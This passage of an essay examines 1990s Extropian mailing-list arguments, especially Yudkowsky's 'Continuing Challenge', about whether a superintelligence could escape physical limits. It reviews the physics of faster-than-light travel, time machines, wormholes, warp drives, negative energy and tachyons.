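A sharper argument came from a thread that Ramez Naam began on 12 October 1997. In *Constraints on the "singularity"*, Naam (1997) thought it "a bit disingenuous" to speak of a singularity when the best current models showed bounded or merely exponential growth. He argued that the speed of light would limit how fast a Power could expand and send signals within its brain, and that Planck's constant seemed to limit how finely anyone could build. He asked where the curve would level off, but allowed that future physics might remove the constraints. Sandberg found it "fairly obvious" that technology could have no vertical asymptote, because the Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of given size and energy can hold.

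Yudkowsky answered Naam with what he called a Continuing Challenge. Anyone who wanted to place a physical constraint on the Powers "must first place it on me", and he would refute it. Naam had asked how much computing power could fit in a given volume, and Yudkowsky replied that there was no limit if negative matter cancelled the mass. He said the universe could hold an "infinite" amount. Naam had also asked how long a Power from Earth would need to fill the galaxy. Yudkowsky replied that it could fill the entire universe in no time, and "finish before they started".

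Sandberg asked for rules, arguing that the challenge was useful only if Yudkowsky kept to known laws of physics, or to likely extrapolations that he marked as such. Otherwise, Sandberg argued, Yudkowsky could always win by invoking "unobtainium", angels from the end of time, or "the pink unicorn force".

On the evening of 13 October Yudkowsky accepted a version of this. He would not plead that general relativity might be wrong. But his opponents had to name a limit that was "mathematically unbreakable" under the laws as physicists then knew them. Set out in full, his argument was roughly this:

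1. A limit binds a superintelligence only if known law makes breaking it impossible in the sense in which two even numbers cannot add up to an odd one.
2. If known law permits a single situation in which the limit fails, the limit is only practical.
3. General relativity permits situations in which things outrun light or return to their own past.
4. A practical limit is one that humans cannot think of a way around, and a superintelligence may think of one.
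5. So these limits do not bind a superintelligence unless the doubter, whom he called the "Constraintarian", can prove that they are unbreakable.

Yudkowsky's chief example was the Tipler cylinder, an infinitely long, extremely dense cylinder spinning at nearly the speed of light. Frank Tipler had shown that general relativity allows closed timelike curves around such a cylinder. These are paths through spacetime that return to their own past without locally travelling faster than light. Yudkowsky inferred that physics "explicitly permits" computers of infinite speed.

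The fourth premise is the weak step, because some limits are neither mathematically unbreakable nor due to a lack of ideas. The laws of physics determine only what follows from a given starting point. A ball thrown upward at 10 metres a second rises about 5 metres. Newton's equations also allow a ball to pass a height of 100 metres, but only if it is thrown faster, and someone who throws at 10 metres a second cannot get it that high by understanding the equations better.

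The gap between what the equations allow and what anyone can bring about is wider in general relativity, because a solution describes a whole spacetime, including all of its past and future. In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel found a solution in which the universe rotates and a traveller can visit his own past. Sandberg mentioned it in his reply and saw no reason why "we would be living in one of them". He added that if our universe is close to the uniform, expanding kind that cosmologists describe, nobody can travel around it in less than a certain time. A superintelligence that arises in such a universe can't go back and set the whole of it rotating.

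The Tipler cylinder has the same defect in a cruder form, since it must be infinitely long and nobody can build that from a finite amount of matter. Clark had raised this on the list ten months earlier, saying that nobody knew whether a finite cylinder would work. Sandberg (1996) agreed, but added that general relativity had other solutions of the kind, such as warp drives and traversable wormholes. This was Yudkowsky's best defence, because only one of the many loopholes had to be buildable. But that depends on the physics of each device, and the existence of a solution does little to show that a device can be built. In August 1999 Robert Bradbury, another list member, proposed, half in jest, a "Use of Magic Physics" warning for anyone who relied on infinite lengths or negative mass. Sandberg replied that some people thought a long but finite cylinder would work, although nobody could solve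 the equations exactly and the cylinder would be hard to keep from collapsing into a ball.

Yudkowsky's slogan for his second premise was "One flaw, no law". Sandberg had said that general relativity seemed to rule out negative energy, an energy density below that of empty space, except in the Casimir effect, which occurs between two metal plates a tiny distance apart. Yudkowsky answered, "So do your computing between two charged plates!" (The plates are in fact uncharged.) He compared a law with one exception to a secure computer system with one back door. He was right that a single exception makes a universal statement false. But a back door either lets an intruder in or doesn't, whereas physical exceptions vary in size, and a small one can leave a limit in place for most practical purposes.

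The slogan is also too broad. The laws that govern single particles permit a smashed cup to reassemble itself, so by this rule the arrow of time is only a practical limit too. But an outcome can be permitted by the equations without being available for use. If a hundred gas molecules are moving at random in a box, known law allows them all to gather in the left half, but the chance of this at any moment is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. An engineer could push them there with a piston, but that would take at least as much energy as the compressed gas could give back.

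Yudkowsky sometimes broke the rule he had accepted by relying on ideas outside known physics. To argue that relativity's speed limit leaks "like a sieve", he listed tachyons, which are hypothetical particles that nobody has detected, and quantum gravity, a theory that nobody has completed. To argue that computers could do more than ordinary computation allows, he relied on something he remembered from a book by the physicist Roger Penrose but could not find again.

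Saying that nobody has proved light speed will bind every future machine is different from saying that a superintelligence will outrun light, and whoever makes either claim owes evidence for it. Yudkowsky made the second, bolder claim on 12 October. A day later he wrote that his point was "not necessarily that a given technology is feasible". The Challenge can support that weaker position, but the bold forecasts need other evidence. It is also not enough that a forecast can't be disproved, because the same can be true of forecasts that contradict each other. For example, nobody can disprove that all superintelligences will leave the universe, or that the first one will seal it so that none can leave.

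Naam called the Challenge a straw man, since he had said from the start that a future being might see past the apparent limits. He wanted to know what a plateau would look like if the known constraints held, and he described the reply that someone smarter would work everything out as "sticking your head in the sand". His question was sensible, and the Challenge did not answer it. The exchange did not settle opinion. In a May 2001 message, Sandberg was replying to a correspondent who still had the impression that many of those who had thought hardest about the Singularity believed progress had no upper limit.

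### Laws that physicists have revised

Yudkowsky appealed to history to put the burden of proof on doubters. He cited the pace of technology and "the past history of failure", and remarked in passing that the laws of physics "change all the time, anyway". The implicit argument is that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, and physicists have replaced even their most fundamental theories, so the limits in today's theories will probably turn out not to hold either.

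Naam had suggested a milder version earlier the same day, in which technology advances quickly until it nears the limits of existing theory, then slows until a new theory allows another round of growth. On this view, nobody can tell in advance how far the next round will go.

Much of the history concerns mistakes about engineering rather than about the laws of physics. Sceptics denied that heavy machines could fly, even though birds were heavier than air and flew. Their failure shows that people underestimate what the laws allow, but it is poor evidence about whether people are wrong about the laws themselves.

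The move from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's is a better test because it replaced a fundamental theory. In Newton's theory, a body with mass *m* and speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*², which is finite at every speed, so a steady push will carry a rocket past the speed of light. In Einstein's theory, kinetic energy is the body's total energy minus its energy at rest, and it grows without bound as the body nears the speed of light.

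Newton's and Einstein's formulas for kinetic energy almost agree at low speeds. For a body moving at 30 kilometres a second, as fast as the Earth travels round the Sun, they differ by less than one part in a hundred million. At half the speed of light, Einstein's formula gives a figure about 24 per cent higher. Einstein's theory kept the old results wherever people had tested them, but it added a speed limit that Newton's did not contain. An engineer in 1850 who expected the next revolution in physics to make travel easier would have been wrong, because the new limit made it harder.

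Other revisions also brought new limits. Quantum mechanics introduced Planck's constant, which was on Naam's list of constraints, and the Bekenstein bound came from combining quantum theory with gravity and thermodynamics. But some revisions did support the inductive argument. Nuclear physics opened a source of energy that no chemist of 1890 could have foreseen. Fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases more than two million times as much energy as burning a kilogram of coal, so an ultimate limit for power stations calculated from nineteenth-century chemistry would have been wrong by a factor of millions. The conservation of energy still survived, once physicists counted mass as a form of energy.

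A successor to relativity would have to reproduce existing measurements, as Einstein's theory did, and those measurements constrain it tightly. By the end of the 1990s, physicists at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, were giving electrons an energy of about 100 billion electronvolts. By Newton's formula, such an electron should travel at more than 600 times the speed of light, but the electrons stayed just below the speed of light. Any exception to the light-speed limit would therefore have to lie in conditions that nobody has tested, such as extreme gravity or extremely short distances.

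People in the 1990s had good reason to expect new physics of some kind, because general relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together at very small scales. Physicists still haven't reconciled them. This supports the prediction that today's laws of physics will change, but gives no special reason to think the change will remove the particular limit the Extropians wanted removed.

### Minds beyond understanding

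The last argument, which involves no particular law, starts from Vinge's statement that people must discard their models once greater-than-human intelligence appears. The reasoning is that a superintelligence would exceed humans as humans exceed animals, and a lesser mind cannot predict what it cannot understand, so humans cannot set bounds on what a superintelligence will do. In the 1997 thread, Yudkowsky supported this by saying that it seemed "intuitively, if not formally" as impossible for a human to predict a transhuman as for an abacus to simulate a PowerPC 604, a fast processor of the day.

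Finney (1998) examined the popular version, in which a posthuman stands to a human as a human stands to an insect. He argued that insects probably understand nothing, so the comparison has to be about their working model of their surroundings. A butterfly's model makes it avoid large animals, including humans. Since some humans do try to catch butterflies, the model is accurate at its own level of detail. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have flourished alongside people without understanding anything of human life. Humans might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans while missing nearly everything in their thoughts. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might yield such predictions.

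Finney's analogy shows that partial prediction is possible, but physical limits need not be among the predictable parts. A butterfly that could generalise might wrongly conclude that nothing kills from a distance, because it knows nothing of insecticide. Sandberg (1999) gave a further argument for physical limits in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, writing that the laws of physics constrain intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology". Similarly, someone who plays chess badly cannot foresee a grandmaster's next move, but can be certain that the grandmaster's bishop will stay on squares of one colour, because the rules require it. People have to infer the laws of physics from experiments, so they can be less sure of them than of the rules of chess. Confidence in a physical limit should therefore depend mainly on the evidence for the law behind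 it, rather than on how well anyone understands the mind subject to it.

Sullivan doubted whether the mystery would be as deep as Yudkowsky supposed. In December 1996 Sullivan borrowed three programming languages from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In BlooP a program may repeat a step only a number of times fixed in advance. FlooP drops this restriction and can compute anything that any known kind of computer can. GlooP would be more powerful still, but as far as anyone knows there is no such language. Someone who saw the enormous leap from BlooP to FlooP might wrongly expect another. Sullivan suggested that human minds might already be in FlooP's position. Powers would then invent things that humans could never have invented in any practical time, but humans could still follow the results, at least in theory. Yudkowsky had extrapolated upwards from the differences he saw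 between human minds, and Sullivan warned that the curve "could plateau at some universal point".

He readily admitted that he might be wrong, and his proposal depends heavily on the words "in theory". A person with enough paper can check any computation step by step, but a proof with a trillion steps would take longer than a lifetime. His other examples are more convincing. He wrote that if somebody turned the whole Earth into a brain to solve one game of the card puzzle FreeCell, the event would be perfectly comprehensible, and he would still call it a Singularity. In 1998 he added that, from what he had heard, no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Companies produce things that no individual can fully understand, but the 747 still obeys the laws of aerodynamics, so being impossible to understand does not free something from physical limits.

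If superintelligence is wholly opaque to humans, as Yudkowsky held, then nobody can say whether it will exceed the speed of light. That ignorance should make a sceptic less certain that it never will, but it does not make faster-than-light travel probable. Showing that would take some positive information about what a superintelligence could do, and the argument's own premise is that there is none. Yudkowsky nevertheless told Naam that the computing power of Powers is infinite, which someone who knows nothing about their abilities cannot know. Sandberg made this complaint in the same thread. He said that every case he had seen against the curve flattening out came down to "maybe SI will circumvent it" (SI being short for superintelligence), and he did not think that invoking "unknown, unknowable future beings" was a good way to make projections.

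Mitchell Porter, a contributor from Australia, closed the 1998 discussion by announcing what would really happen at the Singularity, which he said he had discovered by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He reported that superintelligences would be incomprehensible to humans and would not expand in all directions at just below the speed of light, and that change would accelerate forever.

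## Does known physics allow faster-than-light travel or time travel?

Ten months before Yudkowsky issued his Continuing Challenge, he and Clark were arguing about the speed of light. Clark (1996), in *The Singularity and the Impossible*, gave odds on things he believed could never happen. He put the chance that he was wrong about faster-than-light travel at one in ten billion, though he admitted this was only a gut feeling. Within a week he complained that he had heard of no theory in which "The speed of light is whatever I make it". Yudkowsky replied on 15 December: "Curved spacetime = tilted light cones."

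A light cone is the set of events that a signal travelling no faster than light can reach from a given event. On a diagram with time running upwards and distance across, a flash of light traces out a cone, and every material object stays inside the cones along its path. Gravity tilts the cones, and at the edge of a black hole they lean so far inwards that every path open to a traveller leads further in. Clark (1996) replied in *Singularity Worship* that there is a limit to how far a cone can tilt and that a particle always stays inside its own cone.

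Each of them was partly right. Hawking (1992), in *Chronology protection conjecture*, had set out the position four years earlier. Within any small region, everything travels slower than light and forward in time, as Clark said. But spacetime as a whole may have a shape with a short cut between distant places, or a path into the past. Hawking described a space in which the light cones around a circle gradually tip in the direction of the circle. Once they have tipped far enough, a traveller can go round the circle and arrive at the moment she left, while staying inside her own light cone and moving forward in time by her own watch.

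Clark knew of one object that might tilt the cones that far, the cylinder Tipler had studied in 1974. He doubted whether a finite one would work, and he objected that a real cylinder would fly apart because no known force could hold it together at such a speed. The next day Finney pointed out that there were now several other ideas, including wormholes and the physicist Miguel Alcubierre's "warp drive", and that they raised the difficult question of time travel.

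Physicists have since found many more such arrangements in theory. Apart from a few disputed claims, each one that would allow faster-than-light travel or travel into the past needs negative energy, an infinite amount of matter, a universe unlike ours, or a singularity, where general relativity breaks down.

### Why outrunning light leads to the past

Suppose one observer gives an event the time *t* and the position *x*. In special relativity, a second observer, who moves at speed *v* in the *x* direction, gives the same event the time

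t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

where γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Because the formula includes position, the two observers disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Now let a ship travel at speed *u* for a time *t*, covering the distance *ut*. For the second observer, the trip lasts

t′ = γt(1 − uv/c²)

If a ship travels slower than light, every observer finds that it arrives after it leaves. If it travels at twice the speed of light, an observer moving in the same direction at more than half the speed of light finds that it arrives before it leaves.

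That is strange but harmless while the ship stays far away. The trouble comes when it returns:

1. The ship leaves Earth at *t* = 0 and instantly reaches a star 10 light years away, so it arrives at *t* = 0 and *x* = 10.
2. It meets a space station moving outward at 0.6*c*, for which γ is 1.25. By the station's reckoning, the ship has arrived at t′ = 1.25 × (0 − 0.6 × 10) = −7.5 years.
3. The ship flies home instantly by the station's reckoning, so it reaches Earth at t′ = −7.5 years.
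4. On Earth *x* is 0, so t′ = 1.25*t*, and the date by Earth's calendar is *t* = −6.

The ship gets home six years before it set out. Even without instant travel, a ship returns before it left if it goes at twice the speed of light each way (measured from Earth going out and from the station coming back) and the station recedes at more than 0.8*c*. Clark's odds were consistent with this link between faster-than-light travel and time travel, since he gave faster-than-light signals and messages to the past the same one-in-a-billion chance.

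The calculation assumes that the drive works equally well for the station as for Earth, as the principle of relativity requires, since no state of steady motion is special. But if the machinery picks out one frame of reference, all the trips might share a single order of events, and nobody could return before leaving. A published example is the Krasnikov tube, a corridor of altered spacetime that a ship lays behind it while travelling slower than light, so that the trip back takes almost no time. In a column for the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, the physicist John Cramer reported that Allen Everett and Thomas Roman had found that one such tube does not allow time travel. Two tubes running in opposite directions make a time machine. In Cramer's example, astronauts go out to the star Deneb by one tube, come back by the other, and reach Earth 3,260 years before they left.

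On the list, one contributor argued that these paradoxes were a good reason to doubt any method of faster-than-light travel. Jay Reynolds Freeman objected that apparent paradoxes had often led to advances in science. The contributor replied with the example of a ship that flies faster than light into a star about to explode, claiming that some observers would see the explosion destroy the ship and others would see the ship pass through safely beforehand. The example doesn't work, because the ship crosses the star's position at one moment in the star's own history, and all observers agree whether that moment comes before the explosion. They can disagree only about the order of events in different places. To create a real contradiction, the ship would have to return to its own past and, for example, prevent its own launch.

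### Gödel's universe and Tipler's cylinder

Gödel's universe rotates, does not expand, and requires a negative cosmological constant (a uniform energy of empty space that pulls matter together instead of pushing it apart). Our universe is expanding, and its cosmological constant appears to be positive.

The list's discussion of Tipler's cylinder soon turned to Clark's objection about strength. Lorrey (1996) claimed that neutronium, the matter of neutron stars, holds itself together by its own gravity. Sandberg had answered that it resists compression very well but has no tensile strength, and that fast rotation would lower the pressure until the neutronium turned back into ordinary matter. Sandberg also wondered whether someone might travel into the past in the instant before the bursting cylinder destroyed the effect.

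Hawking had already largely answered Clark's other question, about length. He used the weak energy condition, the assumption that no observer anywhere measures a negative energy density. His theorem concerns a time machine built in a limited region, starting from ordinary space. Such a region has a boundary beyond which the starting conditions no longer determine what happens. The light rays that make up this boundary wind round and round inside the machine when traced back in time, so they must spread apart when traced forward. Matter with positive energy only focuses light. Hawking proved that without negative energy the rays cannot spread as the boundary requires, so the time machine cannot form.

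A finite cylinder of neutronium therefore cannot allow time travel, however long or strong it is, unless it collapses into a singularity. The theorem does not cover singularities or effects that come in from infinitely far away, and earlier solutions relied on these to avoid negative energy. The closed timelike curves in spinning black holes lie behind a singularity, and those in Gödel's solution depend on conditions at infinity. In 1991 Richard Gott found closed timelike curves around two infinitely long cosmic strings (extremely thin, dense threads that may have formed in the early universe) as they rush past each other. Hawking called the example worrying because it uses no negative energy, and then showed that finite loops of string would not work.

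Nobody in the December 1996 thread mentioned this theorem. It counters Yudkowsky's use of the cylinder in the Continuing Challenge because it rules out a whole class of machines, whatever their specific design, and leaves him only negative energy as a way forward.

### Wormholes without time travel

*Extropy*, the Extropians' magazine, published a serious case for wormholes in issue no. 11. The article, by Michael Clive Price, survives online as *Traversable Wormholes*. It describes how the astronomer Carl Sagan asked physicists for a plausible means of fast travel for his novel *Contact*. Kip Thorne and his students at the California Institute of Technology started with an open wormhole and asked what kind of matter would keep it open. Michael Morris and Thorne published the result in 1988.

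Light rays converge as they enter one mouth of a wormhole and spread out as they leave the other. Only negative energy makes converging rays spread again, so the throat must contain some. Price estimated that an opening one metre across needs a negative mass of about 10^27 kilograms, roughly half the mass of Jupiter. He thought that civilisations "populated by such super-intelligences" would soon be able to build such wormholes, and the rest of his article assumes mass production.

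A wormhole becomes a time machine if one mouth makes a round trip. If the mouth leaves at 0.8*c* and returns after ten years by the clocks at home, its own clock has advanced only six years. But anyone looking through the throat sees that the clocks at both mouths agree, so a person who enters the travelled mouth in year ten comes out of the home mouth in year six.

Price hoped to allow fast travel without creating a time machine. He relied on work by the physicist Matt Visser, who argued that quantum effects would destroy the wormhole or push its mouths apart just before they formed one. Suppose a probe carries one mouth towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.25 million light years away, constantly accelerating at one Earth gravity. The flight takes about fifteen years by the probe's clock. A colonist who waits fifteen years at home and then steps through the wormhole arrives at Andromeda more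 than two million years in the future, by the galaxies' common time. If she steps back, she finds that only fifteen years have passed at home. Her return is faster than light, but it can't cause a paradox, because a radio message sent from Earth when she gets back would reach Andromeda years after she had left.

Price called the shared time of such a network "empire-time". In 1996 Sandberg described the same possibility as "tame" faster-than-light travel, which never violates causality, and thought it might be possible even if general time travel was not. This is the most careful version of the faster-than-light claim that any Extropian made. Wormholes could also bring distant places within reach quickly, and Price's table gives a ship time of about 24 years to the edge of the observable universe. But the first mouth must still travel slower than light, so the network cannot fill the universe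 "in zero time", which Yudkowsky told Naam a Power could do.

Hawking's paper raises a problem for this plan that Price did not discuss. Hawking adapted a theorem by Robert Geroch to show that making a new wormhole in a limited region, without a singularity, also creates closed timelike curves. If time machines are impossible, as Price assumed, then so is making wormholes that way. A builder would have to find an existing wormhole and enlarge it, or rely on a theory of quantum gravity that nobody yet has.

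### Alcubierre's warp drive

In 1994 Alcubierre described a bubble in which a ship could reach a star in less time than light takes through ordinary space. Spacetime contracts in front of the bubble and expands behind it, and the region inside moves forward. The ship can stay at rest within that region, and its clock keeps pace with clocks at home. *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"* (Pfenning and Ford, 1997) compares this to the motion of distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries them apart at enormous speeds, although each is nearly at rest in its own neighbourhood.

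In units where *c* is 1, the distances and times in Alcubierre's spacetime obey

ds² = −dt² + [dx − v f(r) dt]² + dy² + dz²

Here *v* is the speed of the bubble, *r* is the distance from its centre, and *f* is a number that equals 1 inside the bubble and falls to 0 outside. Where *f* is 0, the equation describes the flat spacetime of special relativity. Objects at rest inside the bubble, where *f* is 1, are carried along with it at speed *v*. Spacetime is curved only in the bubble's wall, where *f* changes.

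Einstein's equations then give the energy density that the wall must have. With the gravitational constant also set to 1, it is

−(1/32π) v² (ρ/r)² (df/dr)²

where ρ is the distance from the line of travel. Every factor after the minus sign is a square, so the density is never positive. It is most negative in a ring around the middle of the bubble. The sign does not depend on whether the bubble outruns light, so even a slow bubble of this type needs negative energy.

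### How much negative energy can anyone have?

The energy conditions, which Sandberg cited against Yudkowsky in October 1997, are assumptions that physicists add to Einstein's equations because ordinary matter satisfies them. Quantum theory permits exceptions. The best known is the Casimir effect, which Sandberg himself had accepted as an exception. Fewer wavelengths of the electromagnetic field fit between two close metal plates than in the space outside, so the gap has less energy than empty space, and the plates pull together. In December 1996 Amara Graps suggested the effect to the list as a power source for Alcubierre's drive, although she thought nobody had confirmed it in a laboratory. The following October, Clark reported that experimenters had measured the force.

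The amount of negative energy is tiny. For ideal plates a distance *a* apart, the energy density is −π²ħc/(720a⁴), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Two plates a metre square and a thousandth of a millimetre apart would have about −4 × 10^−10 joules between them, equivalent to the mass of about three hydrogen atoms. Price's one-metre wormhole needs some 10^53 times as much. Bringing the plates closer increases the density, but nobody can take the energy out of the gap and use it elsewhere, and the plates have far more positive mass of their own. Universe Today's *What Rules Actually Prohibit Us From Building a Warp Drive?* noted that the weak energy condition holds again when one averages over the plates' surroundings.

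Yudkowsky wanted negative matter that a Power could pile up in any quantity to cancel the mass of a computer. Sandberg objected that if such matter existed, the vacuum would decay into it. Conservation of energy normally prevents this, because making particles takes energy. But if some particles had negative energy, they could form in the vacuum alongside ordinary particles with no net input of energy, and nothing would stop the process once it began. Empty space has been stable for billions of years, which is strong evidence against any such particles that interact with ordinary matter. Yudkowsky's advice to compute between the plates overlooks the difference between negative matter and the Casimir effect, which is a small, fixed energy shortfall and gives no reason to expect that negative matter exists.

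Quantum theory also limits how long negative energy can last. Laurence Ford began to derive these limits, called quantum inequalities, in 1978. As Cramer explained in another *Analog* column, one averages the energy density at a place over a time *T*, and the result can be no more negative than

Kħ/(c³T⁴)

where *K* is a number much smaller than 1. If the negative energy has to last twice as long, the limit on its density becomes sixteen times as strict.

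Pfenning and Ford applied this to the warp bubble. They used the inequality for flat spacetime, which holds only over times so short that the curved wall looks flat, so they chose a time one-tenth of the relevant scale. They found that the wall could be no thicker than about 100 × (v/c) Planck lengths, where v is the bubble's speed and c is the speed of light. The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres, is the scale at which physicists expect the present theory of gravity to fail. At the speed of light, the wall could be at most about 10^−33 metres thick, far thinner than a proton.

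A thin wall is expensive. For a bubble of radius *R* and wall thickness Δ, the energy formula adds up to a negative mass of about

(c²/G) × (v/c)² × R²/(12Δ)

where *G* is the gravitational constant. A bubble 100 metres in radius, moving at the speed of light with a wall one metre thick, would need about half the mass of the Sun. With the thickest wall that Pfenning and Ford allow, it needs about 7 × 10^62 kilograms. Pfenning (1998), in *Quantum Inequality Restrictions on Negative Energy Densities in Curved Spacetimes*, put the total at a hundred billion times the mass of the visible universe.

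This estimate uses the inequality for one simple kind of quantum field, so it does not prove that warp drives are impossible. Chris Van Den Broeck later reduced the total enormously by changing the shape of the bubble, although his version still needs negative energy. But the obstacle is a shortage of negative energy, which greater intelligence does not supply. A superintelligence could overcome it only if the inequalities failed for some field or in some condition that physicists have not studied.

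### Would a time machine destroy itself?

If someone obtained enough negative energy, Hawking's theorem would no longer rule out a time machine. But his chronology protection conjecture is that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from appearing. Quantum theory predicts fluctuations even in empty space. When a loop through time has almost closed, a fluctuation can travel round it, return nearly to where and when it began, and reinforce itself. Hawking calculated that the energy density should grow without limit as the loop closes, and that its gravity would probably resist the warping that produced the loop. In 1999, Finney recalled the list's version of this argument, in which virtual particles amplify themselves on each pass until a burst of energy collapses the wormhole.

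Sung-Won Kim and Thorne agreed that the disturbance would grow, but they thought quantum gravity would cut it off just before the loop closed, leaving it too small for any instrument to detect. Hawking replied that their measure of closeness depends on the observer, and that under a measure all observers share, the disturbance at the cut-off is large enough to change spacetime completely. Neither side could settle the matter without a theory of quantum gravity, and there is still no accepted one.

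Other parts of the argument remain unproved. Hawking wrote that he was "almost sure" the energy becomes infinite in every quantum state of his simplest example, but he had no rigorous proof. He also expected the light rays at the edge of a time machine to generally start from closed paths, which later authors called fountains. Chruściel and Isenberg (1994), in *On the dynamics of generators of Cauchy horizons*, gave examples showing that this isn't the general case. Kay and colleagues (1996) then proved that the standard quantum theory of a simple field breaks down at certain points on the edge of any time machine of Hawking's kind. They read this as support for the conjecture, but it could also mean only that physicists need a better theory for those points.

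Visser used several examples in *From wormhole to time machine* (1992) to argue that the universe has a "defense in depth" against time machines, so that a builder who overcame one obstacle would meet another. Amos Ori and Yoav Soen later tried to avoid the obstacles with a time machine whose crucial region contains only positive energy. Olum argued in *The Ori-Soen time machine* (1999) that trying to build it from normal matter might produce a singularity where the path into the past should have been, a possible example of this defense.

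Besides the quantum effects, Sandberg had suggested another possibility in 1996, following the Russian physicist Igor Novikov. Travellers might reach the past, but whatever they did there would already be part of the history they came from. That would remove the paradoxes while still allowing time travel.

Hawking added, half-jokingly, that "hordes of tourists from the future" have not invaded us. But he noted earlier in the same paper that a time machine could not take anyone back to before it was built. This weakens his evidence, because if nobody has built one yet, no tourists could have arrived. The same restriction rules out the boldest claim in Yudkowsky's reply to Naam, that a Power could fill the universe and "finish before they started", since even a Power with a working time machine could not reach a time before the machine existed.

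### Warp drives since 2021

Recent work has removed the need for negative energy from some warp drives, mainly those slower than light. Bobrick and Martire (2021), in *Introducing Physical Warp Drives*, showed that slower-than-light bubbles can consist entirely of positive energy. They also gave a new argument that faster-than-light bubbles may always violate the weak energy condition. They pointed out that an accelerating Alcubierre-type bubble breaks conservation of energy because it changes its own energy and momentum, and that nobody had yet presented a proper solution for an accelerating warp drive.

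In *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution*, Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024) surrounded the passengers with a stable shell of ordinary matter and added a warping similar to Alcubierre's inside it. Their numerical calculation satisfied all the energy conditions. The bubble travels at a constant speed below that of light, so the shell needs some other means of reaching that speed, and the design does not yet improve on a rocket as a way of travelling fast.

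The exception is Erik Lentz's claim to have found bubbles that carry passengers faster than light using only positive energy. *Hyper-Fast Positive Energy Warp Drives* (Lentz, 2022) describes them as the first to satisfy the weak energy condition. Lentz listed several remaining problems, including the dominant energy condition, which forbids energy from flowing faster than light. Bobrick and Martire wrote that their own conclusions did not support his claim. Visser and colleagues reached the opposite result in a 2021 preprint, *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition*, which *Perfect fluid warp drive solutions with the cosmological constant* (2021) cites alongside Lentz's work. The null condition is the version of the weak condition for light rays. It is less strict, so a bubble that violates it also violates the weak condition. Proving that a bubble satisfies the weak condition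 is difficult partly because the proof must cover all observers, and the energy density may be positive for some but negative for others moving quickly through the same point.

| Solution | Speed | Energy | Main open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcubierre (1994) | Any | Negative | Finding enough negative energy |
| Bobrick and Martire | Slower than light | Positive | No accelerating version |
| Lentz | Faster than light | Positive, by his account | Others dispute the energy claim |
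| Fuchs and colleagues | Slower than light, constant | Satisfies all the conditions | Getting it moving |

*Warp drive dynamic solutions considering different fluid sources* (2021) suggests another route, in which a large positive cosmological constant might make up for the negative energy in Alcubierre's bubble. The constant that astronomers infer from the expansion of the universe corresponds to less than a billionth of a joule per cubic metre. But a bubble moving at the speed of light with a wall one metre thick needs about 10^42 joules per cubic metre, and nobody knows how to raise the constant locally.

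Even Lentz's bubble would be hard to steer. If a bubble outruns light, no signal from the ship inside can reach the front wall, so the crew could not create or control that wall. Quantum effects may also destroy the bubble. According to Universe Today, the physicist Stefano Finazzi and colleagues calculated that radiation inside such a bubble might reach 10^30 kelvins, and that energy would build up exponentially at the front wall until the bubble became unstable. Bubbles slower than light avoid this problem. Faster ones still face the old limits, and *Hyperwave* (2023), a proposal to send messages by warp bubble, accepts that quantum inequalities force the walls close to the Planck scale.

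In *Humanly traversable wormholes* (2021), Juan Maldacena and Alexey Milekhin described a wormhole wide enough for a person, using quantum negative energy and a speculative extra dimension. The trip would feel short to the traveller, but measured by clocks outside, it would take longer than light needs to cover the same distance through ordinary space.

### Quantum collapse and tachyons

Two items on Yudkowsky's 1997 list of leaks in relativity do not depend on curved spacetime. They are tachyons and the "instantaneous (?)" spread of state-vector reduction, which is the sudden change in a quantum description when somebody makes a measurement.

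Two photons can be entangled, so that their polarisations match although neither has a definite polarisation beforehand. Anna measures one photon at the angle *a*, and Ben, light years away, measures the other at the angle *b*. Each measurement gives a plus or a minus. Quantum mechanics predicts that both get a plus with probability ½cos²(a − b), and that Anna gets a minus while Ben gets a plus with probability ½sin²(a − b). The overall chance that Ben gets a plus is therefore

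½cos²(a − b) + ½sin²(a − b) = ½

Anna's angle no longer appears in the result, so Ben sees the same even mixture of pluses and minuses whatever she does. She therefore cannot send him even a yes or a no. They can see the connection only when they compare their records, which travel no faster than light. Clark (1997), in *Faster than Light*, explained this correctly to Yudkowsky in February, eight months before the Continuing Challenge. Wayne Hayes made the same point that December, adding that experimenters had tested the effect over only a few metres.

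Yudkowsky accepted that there were reasons why the effect could not carry information, but he was attracted to the idea of an influence without information. He suggested that even if someone used it to communicate, one could still argue that no information had passed. But if Ben can learn from his photon which message Anna chose, he has received information in the ordinary sense of the word, and relativity's limit applies. Clark gave a comparison in *Things that go faster than light* (1997). A man at the centre of a hollow sphere two light years wide swings a laser round in one second, and a year later the spot on the wall travels more than six light years in a second. No photon travels faster than light, and nobody at one point on the wall can use the spot to send a message to another.

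Tachyons are particles that would always travel faster than light. In units where *c* is 1, an ordinary particle of mass *m*, energy *E* and momentum *p* obeys E² − p² = m², and for a tachyon m² is negative. Clark told the list that physicists had looked for tachyons and found none, and that tachyons would make it possible to communicate with the past. Price had already listed them in *Extropy* among the failed routes, along with quantum collapse.

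Quantum theory gives a stronger reason to discount tachyons than the lack of sightings. It treats a particle as a wave in a field, and Baez and Chase worked through the equation for such a wave when the squared mass, m², is negative. If the momentum is small enough, the squared energy, E², is negative too, and the wave grows exponentially instead of oscillating. Any disturbance that starts in a limited region still spreads no faster than light. One can exclude the growing waves by assumption, but the remaining waves cannot be confined to a limited region, so nobody could use them to send a message from one place to another.

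The university notes *Tachyons* explain that physicists therefore take a negative m² as a sign that the state they have called empty space is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. The field moves away from that state and settles into another, where its particles have ordinary masses and travel slower than light.

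## Could a superintelligence have nearly unlimited computing power and matter?

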